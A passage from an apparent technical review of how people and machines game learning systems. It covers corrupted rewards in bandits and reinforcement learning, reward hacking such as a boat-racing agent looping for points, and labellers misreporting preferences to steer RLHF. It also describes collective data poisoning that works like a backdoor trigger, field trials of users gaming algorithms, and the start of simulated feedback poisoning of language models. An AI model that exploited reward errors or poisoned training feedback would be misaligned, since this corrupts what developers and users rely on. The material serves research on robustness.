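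Other researchers have built algorithms for arbitrary corruption, in which an attacker may raise or lower any reward. The strongest that Feng and colleagues cite, from Gupta and colleagues (2019), has a bound that grows with $K$ times $B$ instead of $B$. For an app with fifty restaurants, each unit of manipulation can then add up to fifty times as much to the bound. That guarantee is needlessly weak if the only threat is free desserts, but a platform that can't stop its sellers from attacking one another may have to accept it. There is also a solution based on medians for a version of the problem in which each reward has a fixed chance of being arbitrary.

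Dong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, extend the model to systems that pick several options at once, such as a crowdsourcing platform that selects a group of workers to label a customer's data. Workers may misrepresent their results to improve their chances of selection. The algorithm scores worker $i$ at time $t$ as

$$\tilde\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2K_i}} + \frac{B_{\max}}{K_i}$$

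where $\tilde\mu_i$ is the worker's average so far, $K_i$ is the number of jobs behind it and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget that any worker has. The last term keeps a good worker in contention while a rival's early results may still be fake. With $m$ workers, the regret is at most of order $m\log T + mB_{\max}$.

The platform has to know $B_{\max}$, which seems hard to find out. The bound also treats all workers as if they had the largest budget. If one of fifty workers can fake 100 units and the rest can fake none, $mB_{\max}$ is 5,000 although the budgets add up to 100. Dong and colleagues present their assumption as weaker than the earlier one because Feng and colleagues' algorithm has to know how much each option has spent so far. That looks like a misreading, since the spending term in the earlier formula is the fake part of the average that the algorithm observes, so ordinary UCB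 needs no information about budgets.

The results also depend on what the manipulators want. Restaurants that want visits must pay for their inflated ratings, and eventually the money runs out. Braverman and colleagues (2019) studied a learner choosing among options, such as contractors, that keep part of each reward. Dong and colleagues describe the result as showing that the learner can end up with nothing.

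### Cross-checking a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts without any limit on manipulation. Most of its examples are of reward hacking, where a machine exploits errors, rather than gaming by users. In one, a program in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race. But the model doesn't specify the cause of a false reward, so it also covers people who deceive the system.

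In the model, each state $s$ (a situation the learner can be in) has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The learner sees $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged in a state without corruption. If a broken sensor always reports the maximum reward in some state, then $C_s$ equals 1 there whatever the true reward is.

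Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward and every corruption is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts identically in both, and its true rewards over $t$ rounds in the two worlds add up to $t$. In the kettle shop, a five-star average fits both a good kettle with honest reviewers and a terrible kettle whose reviewers all lied.

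Treating the observed reward as evidence and using Bayes' rule to work out which states are probably corrupt isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct problems where a learner that does this still performs almost as badly as possible, even though as few as two states are corrupt, the learner can move freely, and good rewards are plentiful. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 99% of the attainable reward. The learner finds out about a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, no other observation contradicts it.

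Cross-checking supplies the contradiction. Suppose the learner can observe a state's reward from other states as well, and at most $q$ states give corrupt observations. It can then learn every true reward in finite time if, for each state, one of two conditions holds:

- at least one observation point is known to be safe, or
- there are more than $2q$ observation points, so that a majority vote must be right.

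Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. From each state, the learner observes that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. A wrong value would require both states to be corrupt, so both values must be correct. An ordinary learner would observe only the 0 while in the first state and only the 1 while in the second, so it could not rule out that both states are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

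A laboratory that buys kettles anonymously and tests them would be a safe source for a shop. Without one, the shop needs a majority of honest reviewers, and every fake account counts towards $q$. If a seller has twenty fake accounts, the shop needs at least 21 honest reviewers. The seller can easily open more accounts, so the theorem helps only if the shop can limit how many sources one person controls.

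If cross-checking is impossible, the learner can limit the damage by not insisting on the best-looking option. Everitt and colleagues analyse *quantilisation*, in which the learner picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If $q$ of $|S|$ states are corrupt, the average loss per round is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

That is about 6% when one state in a thousand is corrupt and 19% when one in a hundred is. The result holds only if there are many good states to choose from and the learner can stay in whichever one it picks. A shop that spread its recommendations over all its well-rated kettles would likewise reduce the benefit of faking ratings to reach the top spot.

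The majority vote works because all honest observers of a state report the same number. People who judge a chatbot's answers may honestly disagree because they want different things from it, and then a majority vote can't identify who is telling the truth.

### How one labeller can steer a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers from a language model. Software uses their choices to estimate how much people value each kind of answer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers with high estimated values. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the labellers disagree and each wants the finished model to suit them.

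Each answer has a list of measurable features, and each labeller $i$ has a private weight for every feature. An answer's value to the labeller is the weighted sum of its features. An honest labeller chooses between two answers with some randomness, and the larger the difference in value, the more often she picks the one she values more. If the difference is 0.4, for instance, she picks it about 60% of the time. A dishonest labeller answers as if her weights were different.

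Let $J_i$ be the value that labeller $i$ gets from the trained model $\hat\pi$. The training method is strategyproof if, for every labeller and whatever data $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ the others supply,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal{D}_i^{*}, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i^{*}$ is honest data and $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ is data from any false set of weights. In words, honesty is always at least as good as lying. A method is ε-strategyproof if lying can never gain anyone more than ε.

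Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that a method that maximises the labellers' total value fails this test. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Bob only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth ¾, so the model learns to give A, and Ann gets ½. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears worth nothing to her, and the reported totals become ½ for A and ¾ for B. The model then learns to give B, which raises Ann's value to ¾ and lowers Bob's to zero.

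A method that protects whoever is worst off can give people even more reason to lie. Suppose Bob values detail and warmth equally, so that A is worth ½ to both Ann and Bob, while B is worth ¾ to Ann and ⅜ to Bob. The method picks A, which has the higher minimum. If Ann tells the same lie as before, she appears to get nothing from A, so B now has the higher minimum and the method picks it instead.

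One liar among many can do far more damage than this. Suppose 99 labellers mildly prefer answer A, and Ann has a tiny preference for B. She finds a feature that only B has and that nobody cares about, herself included, and claims to value it as strongly as the method allows. Her claim can outweigh the other 99 labellers combined. The group then loses almost all the value, while Ann's gain can be arbitrarily small. This is a worst case, in which the 99 together care about as much as one person is allowed to claim. A labeller can make such a claim just by choosing the same way every time where an honest person would waver, because these methods infer the strength of a preference from its consistency.

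### The cost of making honesty pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method (one where no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences) achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value in the worst case. This limit is half with two labellers and 1% with a hundred, and more data doesn't raise it.

The proof treats RLHF as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an election with at least three possible winners can be strategyproof only if one voter dictates the result. A version of the theorem for elections that involve chance also allows lotteries over dictators and over rules that choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose ten labellers each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. An eleventh answer is everybody's second choice and is worth 0.99 to each of them, for a total value of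 9.9. A method that follows one labeller, even one picked at random, chooses an answer with a total value of only 1. A method that reliably chose the eleventh answer would give at least one labeller a reason to pretend to dislike it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get round the limit by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each labeller separately, estimate the weights that best explain that person's choices (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
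2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the model whose total value is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The main condition is that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding warmth without losing detail. The example of Ann and Bob breaks this condition, because more detail there means less warmth. When the condition holds, the model turns a feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if it is negative, so a majority vote decides each feature. Lying about a feature can then only push it in the direction the liar doesn't want, as in the curry example.

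This would be exactly strategyproof if the algorithm could see everyone's weights. Because it has to estimate them, an error can flip the sign of a median, and that leaves a small incentive to lie. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of value} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

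The factor $\kappa_i$ is small if the comparisons shown to labeller $i$ cover everything the model might do, and $\kappa^{*}$ is small if every labeller's comparisons cover what the best model does. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain from lying. But the last term grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubles, each labeller needs four times as many comparisons to keep the term from growing, which is eight times as many in total.

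The first term in the loss is questionable because it relies on the claim that the median weight approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of people mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so jokes would add to the total value. But the median is −0.1 however many people take part, so the algorithm removes the jokes.

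It also needs many comparisons from each identified person. That might suit a team of hired labellers, but not a product like Meta's chatbot, where users rarely gave hearts and one person with many accounts could cast many votes in each median.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. They keep the assumption of weighted features but judge a model by its average effect on people across all the questions it will face. Each question is a choice between two responses, and the model's choice may be partly random.

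In this setting, holding a separate vote on each question is strategyproof, because a vote on one question doesn't affect the others and nobody gains by voting for the response they like less. Picking a labeller at random for each question and using their choice is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as this second procedure if the training questions resemble the ones the model is given later. When labellers always choose the response they prefer, RLHF is strategyproof.

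Real labellers don't always pick the response they prefer, and an inconsistent labeller can still gain by exaggerating. But the same result implies that the most effective exaggeration is to pick the preferred response every time. If all labellers did this, the system would be collecting honest votes.

This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts. They showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a labeller ranks it above another answer, and that this gives labellers a reason to lie. Suppose three labellers rank three answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the two who prefer A falsely put B last, B drops to 6 and A wins with 7.

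The difference lies in how people use the trained model. A lie about B and C doesn't affect A if the model only chooses between two given responses, but it can decide whether A beats B if the model looks for the best of many. A chatbot that writes its own answers is closer to the second case, so Wojtowicz and colleagues' result probably offers less protection in practice than it appears to.

Strategyproofness can also make the results of voting worse. A randomly chosen labeller's choice can be worse than the best compromise by an arbitrarily large factor, typically when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how often such conflicts arise in real judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, with 2,387 people judging the chatbot answers. The losses were limited in all four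 cases, though some people ended up worse off than if the model had answered at random.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up strict strategyproofness and instead bounds how much groups can gain by misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment schemes, some of which can draw out truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments would be especially awkward for a product that gets its feedback from ordinary users, because users could game the payments too.

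### When a group coordinates

Most of these proofs consider people who act alone. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, ask what a group can achieve if its members agree on how to change their data. If the group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the company trains on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^{*} + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

where $P_0$ is the ordinary data and $P^{*}$ is the data the group has altered. In the simplest strategy, members add a rare marker to their data and attach the label they want. Freelancers might put an unusual dash in their résumés and list themselves as database administrators, so that the platform's software learns to connect the dash with that skill. If the software predicts as well as its training data allow, the chance that a marked résumé gets the label is at least

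$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the marker. If that is one in a thousand, a group of 1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. If it is one in a hundred, the group needs about 9% of the population for the same guarantee. The marked résumés from the group have to outnumber the ordinary ones that happen to contain the marker, and everyone else's data are irrelevant. Honest data outweigh false data only where there are honest data, which is why a tiny group can control a corner of the model that nobody else visits.

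Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tags each résumé with up to ten skills. They altered the data themselves and trained the model more than 2,000 times. Changing both the text and labels of fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training examples (under 0.5%) let them reliably control the tags on marked résumés. Longer training made the model easier to steer because it learned the planted pattern more thoroughly.

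Changing labels may be impossible for a real freelancer. If members could only add the dash to résumés that already had the right label, they needed about 10% of that category, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés. Even then the model usually added the desired skill to its list without reliably ranking it first. These experiments measure what happens to marked résumés, not whether the tagging gets worse for everyone else. (Simulated attacks on language models test how much poisoned feedback it takes to corrupt a chatbot.)

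A group can also try to make the software ignore something, such as the length of a video. Members then give their videos the labels they would get if length were unknown. To work these out, they need to know how labels and features are related across the population, which one user can't see but a group can estimate by pooling its data. More generally, Hardt and colleagues show that the less a change reduces the software's accuracy on ordinary data, the smaller the group that can bring it about.

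The group first has to form, and free-riders make that harder. A freelancer who adds the dash after the training is over benefits without having taken part. Suppose the effort of taking part is equivalent to losing 0.2, on a scale where complete success is worth 1, and free-riders get three quarters of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only once the group's success rate exceeds 80%. With a marker that appears in one ordinary résumé in a thousand, the formula guarantees that success rate once the group makes up about 0.5% of the population. Below that size the group may need an organiser who subsidises the first members, and above it everyone has a reason to join.

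Groups can also interfere with each other. If one group attaches the dash to "database administrator" and a slightly larger one attaches it to "web developer", an accurate model learns the larger group's label, and the smaller group fails. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives the first general theory of this interaction, in which the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues this work, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds for groups whose coordination is noisy.

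Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They are thinking of gig workers whose pay and hours depend on a platform's algorithms, and who have few other ways to bargain with it. The company uses the workers' data for its own goals, so on this view the workers may legitimately use the same data for theirs. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places the idea in a longer tradition of collective action that includes "data strikes".

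A data strike is easier to justify than the résumé strategy, because withholding data deceives nobody. The false label on the résumé misleads clients who want to hire a database administrator, and it may displace freelancers who really are database administrators. The résumé strategy is also technically the same as a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons training data so that a hidden trigger produces a chosen output, and the mathematics applies equally to a group of fraudsters.

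Some collective strategies need no false data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes listeners who coordinate how they use their playlists so that a recommender shows under-represented artists to more people. One altered playlist has little effect, but many together can change what the recommender shows. The work stresses that the participants' behaviour is authentic, unlike typical data poisoning. If they actually listen to these songs, they are steering the recommender more than gaming it, though other artists still lose some exposure.

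## Randomised experiments on people who respond to an algorithm

The proofs assume that people work out how a system learns and adjust their behaviour to get more from it. Researchers can test that assumption by assigning treatments at random, so that the groups differ only in the treatment and by luck. Three relevant trials involved a music player, a phone app in Kenya, and discounts on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform.

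### What listeners do when they think likes count

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online for their music-player trial. They excluded 93 for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, leaving 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random whatever the listener did, so the choice of music couldn't explain a difference between groups.

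Before the first session, the researchers varied the incentive. They told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half only that the study would be used to learn what music people in general like. Before the second session, they varied the information. Some participants heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others heard that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest heard nothing new.

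Participants who were told about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told about listening time. Cen and colleagues give the ratio as 1.9 in their abstract, but these averages make it about 1.8. Participants who were told nothing new fell in between. Those who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song than those who were not.

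The information affected listening time less clearly. Cen and colleagues expected people who thought listening time counted to exaggerate their preferences by staying longer on songs they liked and leaving the others sooner. The spread of listening times widened a little, but chance could explain the change once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Were they just pleasing the experimenters?

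Telling people that an algorithm watches their likes comes close to asking them for more likes. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think that participants were doing more than obliging:

- The promise of recommendations changed behaviour without mentioning any button, and nobody saw both versions of the instructions.
- People who heard about listening time used likes and dislikes less, although their instructions didn't mention them.
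- Age groups responded differently. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, but older participants only 1.3 more. A wish to please shouldn't depend on age in this way.

The argument from the promise is the most convincing. It also fits the finding that the promise led frequent users of music services, who had more to gain from good recommendations, to rate 4.7 more songs, while infrequent users rated only 1.5 more. The drop in likes is weaker evidence, because someone eager to please might also stop using a button if told that the algorithm now relied on something else.

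One result doesn't fit the strategic explanation well. If people used the like button to shape their future recommendations, the information about likes should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants brought habits from real platforms. It's also possible that people who weren't promised recommendations wanted to help the study learn accurately. With about 110 people in each of the six groups, the trial could have missed a modest difference. Still, the effect of the promise is stronger evidence of strategic behaviour than the better-known difference in likes.

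The participants' own accounts add a little evidence. After the experiment, the researchers asked whether people ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it elsewhere. About 47% described clear strategic behaviour, 28% described none, and the other answers were ambiguous. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied considerably. The 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question may also have influenced the answers, since it gave examples of strategic behaviour and came just after an experiment about algorithms.

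### When helping the algorithm corrupts the data

A larger number of likes isn't evidence of false likes. Cen and colleagues counted likes and dislikes together, and someone who normally doesn't bother to click might rate every song honestly once clicks seem to matter, which would give the system more good data. But two participants reported giving a thumbs-up to a song by the punk band Blink-182 that they didn't enjoy, because they wanted more punk or rock.

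Such a like does little harm if it only affects the user's own recommendations, as with the skipped cat videos. But if the service pools likes to learn which songs punk fans enjoy, even a well-meant like will lead it to recommend other punk fans a song that the user hated.

Likes do more damage if the company uses them to compare algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that launches a new recommender because it got more clicks in a test, when users were clicking more because they disliked the suggestions and wanted to change them. In the trial, a few words about the algorithm raised the number of ratings by about 80%, although the player chose songs in the same way for everyone. A company that compared two identical recommenders by their likes could therefore prefer one only because their help pages differed.

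Some users do want to mislead the system about their own tastes. One participant clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike, clicks "dislike" on ones they enjoy, and leaves videos playing in an empty room so that the site can't work out their preferences. They use their subscriptions to find what they want to watch.

Cen and colleagues didn't measure whether strategic listeners got better recommendations. They also can't tell how many people behaved strategically, because the experiment compares group averages. Participants were told what the algorithm tracked, which real platforms rarely disclose.

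### Paying Kenyans to change how they use their phones

The phone-app trial in Kenya tested whether gaming led to worse decisions. Björkegren and colleagues built their app to resemble digital credit, in which a lender's software sets the size of people's loans based on how they use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, revised the analysis and some of the results from their 2020 paper. The American Economic Association's website carries an online appendix with the same title, dated August 2026 (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), which suggests that one of the association's journals has accepted or published the paper. The figures below come from the 2025 version unless stated otherwise.

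Björkegren and colleagues illustrate what lenders face with a press report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one firm's loan approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

The researchers installed their app on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. It recorded more than a thousand features of their behaviour, such as calls, texts, app use and battery charging. Financial rules prevented the team from making loans, so the app paid rewards instead. Participants went through three kinds of week:

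1. In control weeks, the app paid a flat fee whatever people did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In weeks with a simple challenge, it paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The team chose both the behaviour and the amount at random.
3. In weeks with a complex challenge, it paid up to 1,000 shillings if its formula guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner. Chance decided which formula the app used and whether the participant could see it.

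The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. They used the same cost model as Hennessy and Goodhart, in which a payment of $\beta$ cents per action should raise the number of actions by $\beta/c$, where $c$ is the cost parameter. They estimated $c$ at about 0.035 for sending a text, so one cent per text should lead to about 29 extra texts a week. In the raw data, the increase was about 25, with a standard error of 16.

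$c$ was 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Paying one cent per call made should bring only about two more calls. Texts received were almost as easy to fake as texts sent, perhaps because friends text back. Average call length was close to impossible to change, with a cost above three million for each extra second.

People also differed in how easily they could fake. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who reported advanced technical skills had an advantage of only 9% on average.

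### A formula that expects people to fake

Faking makes the formula less accurate when people differ in their ability to fake. If some people send five extra texts and others send fifty, the number of texts reflects skill at faking as well as income. Equal faking would do no harm, because the lender could subtract the same number, such as 29, from everyone's total.

The strategy-robust estimator, as Björkegren and colleagues call their method, takes this into account when it sets the weights. In simplified form, it chooses a constant $\alpha$ and weights $\beta$ to minimise

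$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\alpha-\beta^{\top}\left(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the right payment for person $i$, $x_i$ is that person's natural behaviour, and $C_i$ holds the costs of faking. Ordinary least squares would use only $x_i$. The extra term, $C_i^{-1}\beta$, is the faking that the weights will cause. The estimator therefore fits the unfaked data less well but fits better once people respond. The researchers don't know each person's costs, so they average over many draws from the range of ability to fake that they measured.

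For income, the standard method rewarded people for making calls and receiving texts, and penalised them for sending texts, because high earners made more calls but sent fewer texts. The robust method cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.40 to 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which were somewhat harder to fake.

### What happens when people see the formula

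The complex challenges tested both methods against real participants. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid (the root mean squared error), pooled over all the characteristics it predicted.

| Method | Formula secret | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard formula with a public robust one raised the error by 9.3%. The same comparison gave 8% in the 2020 paper, based on fewer weeks and only three characteristics.

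The secret formulas were hard to game because people guessed badly which behaviour would pay. When participants knew only which characteristic the app rewarded, just 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that paid. When they could see the formula, 75.4% did, although chance could explain most of the individual changes. The evidence that people faked their behaviour in response to the simple challenges is much stronger.

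Some features of the trial probably made gaming look more damaging than it usually is. Björkegren and colleagues chose which characteristics to test partly because the two methods gave different formulas for them. They acknowledge that this criterion, which wasn't in their original plan, favours characteristics that are more sensitive to faking. The 2020 paper explains that they also discussed with participants during sign-up how to change different behaviours, which they compare to hiring friendly hackers. On the other hand, a real borrower might have months to experiment, which could make gaming more damaging than it was in the trial.

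Phone behaviour also predicted income poorly. A regression on ten behaviours explained under 3% of the variation, so a formula that ignored phones and paid everyone the same would have had an error only about 1% larger in the control weeks. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage when people could see it was $0.19, well within the margin of error. The pooled result is more secure, and it held when the researchers restored weeks they had excluded because of server failures and a coding mistake.

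### Why retraining may never settle

Companies usually deal with gaming by keeping the formula secret and retraining it on recent data. The retraining can go on forever without reaching a stable formula, even if nothing else changes.

Suppose a lender estimates income from two features, texts sent and calls received. The number of texts predicts income perfectly until people have a reason to fake it. The number of calls predicts income with an error as large as the variation in income, but nobody can fake it. If texts get a weight of 1, people inflate them by unequal amounts, which adds an error three times as large as the variation in income. The inflation shrinks in proportion to the weight.

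The lender starts with data that nobody has faked and puts all the weight on texts. People then fake their texts so heavily that the next version relies mainly on calls. Faking texts is no longer worthwhile, so texts track income almost perfectly in the next batch of data, and the lender goes back to them. The table shows the squared error, on a scale where 1 is the error from guessing the average income for everyone.

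| Version | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Error on its training data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 7.41 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

If the current weight on texts is $b$, the next one is

$$b_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{1+18b^2}$$

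Retraining would leave a weight of exactly one third unchanged. But if the weight is slightly too high, the next one will be too low, with an error a third larger, and the one after will be too high by even more. The swings grow until the weight alternates between 0.94 and 0.06. Even if the lender could hold the weight at one third, the error would be 0.33, slightly worse than the robust formula's 0.31. Retraining fits the weight only to faking that has already happened, whereas the robust method also accounts for how much faking each possible weight would cause.

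Retraining doesn't always fail like this. In the example, the error from faking at full weight is three times the variation in income. If it were less than about 1.4 times, retraining would settle. The result depends on how easily people can fake and how much faking varies between people.

Björkegren and colleagues found the same alternation in a simulation with three features, using numbers chosen to illustrate a bad case. The squared error in use swung between about 4,200 and 1,500 in the early rounds and was still swinging after a thousand rounds, while the robust formula's error was about 7. Each version had an error below 2 on its own training data, so a company that checked only training error would not have noticed the problem.

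Pooling old data with new is a simple improvement. In a similar simulation in the 2020 paper, two rounds of retraining on all the data so far reduced the error from 3,961 to about 8, though it took about a thousand rounds to come within 1% of the robust formula. Retraining also doesn't require measuring how hard it is to fake behaviour, and it can pick up changes unrelated to gaming.

The robust method depends on accurate cost estimates. When the researchers doubled the costs in that simulation and ignored the links between behaviours, the robust formula's error rose from 1.9 to 10.8. Two rounds of pooled retraining reduced it to 2.5. Starting with a robust formula and then retraining on all the data therefore looks better than using either method alone, at least where the true answers arrive quickly, unlike in lending, where the lender has to wait to see who repays.

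Few companies could repeat the Kenyan experiment just to learn how hard faking is. As a cheaper substitute, Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how people would respond to the payments. According to their model, formulas based on these predictions would have achieved about 80% of the robust method's improvement for income, but none for intelligence. They did not test these formulas on participants.

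### Discounts for what is in the cart

The Kenyan participants knew that the app would pay them for changing their behaviour, but customers on Alibaba had to notice for themselves that an action might bring a reward. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* reports an experiment with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. Customers who had products in their shopping carts were randomly assigned to receive a discount on them or not. The discounts doubled sales of the promoted products on the day of the promotion.

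During the following month, customers who had received discounts viewed more products and bought more often. They also put a larger share of the products they viewed into their carts, which the researchers say was "possibly because of their intention to get more shopping cart promotions". They paid lower prices as well, possibly because they were searching strategically for bargains, according to the researchers. The larger cart share and lower prices extended to sellers who had never offered them a discount.

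UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment* gives figures from an earlier working paper on the trial by Dennis Zhang, Hengchen Dai and colleagues, which covered one million users over a month in 2016. The median discount was 13%, and it made customers 116% more likely to buy. The changes over the following month were tiny. Customers viewed 0.53% more products, and the share they put in their carts rose by 0.41%, so someone who would have added 1,000 products would add about four more from the same number of views. They paid 0.02% less for the same items, or two cents on a $100 purchase.

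If customers were adding products to attract discounts, they were gaming the cart, which is supposed to show what they intend to buy. But they may have found the cart useful as a shopping list, or looked at more offers because they were enjoying the site more. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether customers left products in their carts and waited for a discount before buying. Waiting would also be closer to what the patient buyer does in the pricing proofs, because customers give something up by waiting but not by adding a product to a cart.

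UCLA Anderson Review reports that the results still made Alibaba more cautious about targeted promotions. The company decided against rapidly expanding the cart discounts and began to consider incentives other than money. A change of 0.41% matters more to a company with hundreds of millions of customers than to one shop, and customers who had seen many such discounts might have reacted more strongly. Companies that train models to decide who gets an offer face a further risk, because those models might learn from carts that customers filled to get an offer.

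### What random assignment establishes

Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, they can attribute reliable differences in behaviour to the treatments rather than to differences between the people. Beliefs about an algorithm changed how people rated songs, payments changed how Kenyans used their phones, and a single discount affected how customers used their carts for the next month. Random assignment doesn't show why people changed their behaviour. The Kenyans' motive was almost certainly money, but we can only guess at the motive in the Alibaba trial.

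Only the Kenyan trial compared an algorithm's decisions with the right answers, which the team had recorded before the challenges began, so it shows that gaming can make a fixed formula less accurate. None of the three trials tested a model retrained on gamed data. The music player chose songs at random, and the reports on Alibaba describe no model that learned from the carts. In Kenya, the robust method learned from weeks in which the app paid people to fake their behaviour, but the researchers knew which weeks those were and used them to estimate how hard the faking was. They studied repeated retraining only in simulations. A direct test would give a randomly chosen group of users a reason to game the system, then compare a copy trained on their data with a copy trained on the other users' data.

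## Simulated attacks on language models and leaderboards

Researchers have run a similar test on language models with simulated users. They mix false ratings with honest ones, train a model on the mixture, and compare it with the model they started from.

### How a thumbs-up changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. Preference tuning raises the probability of answers people liked and lowers that of answers they disliked. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. Chatbot users rarely supply such pairs. They sometimes press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, but more often give no rating.

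Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that works with single ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For each rated answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the method measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

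Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before. If an answer's probability doubles, $r$ is about 0.69, and if it stays the same, $r$ is 0. Training then adjusts the model to make this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

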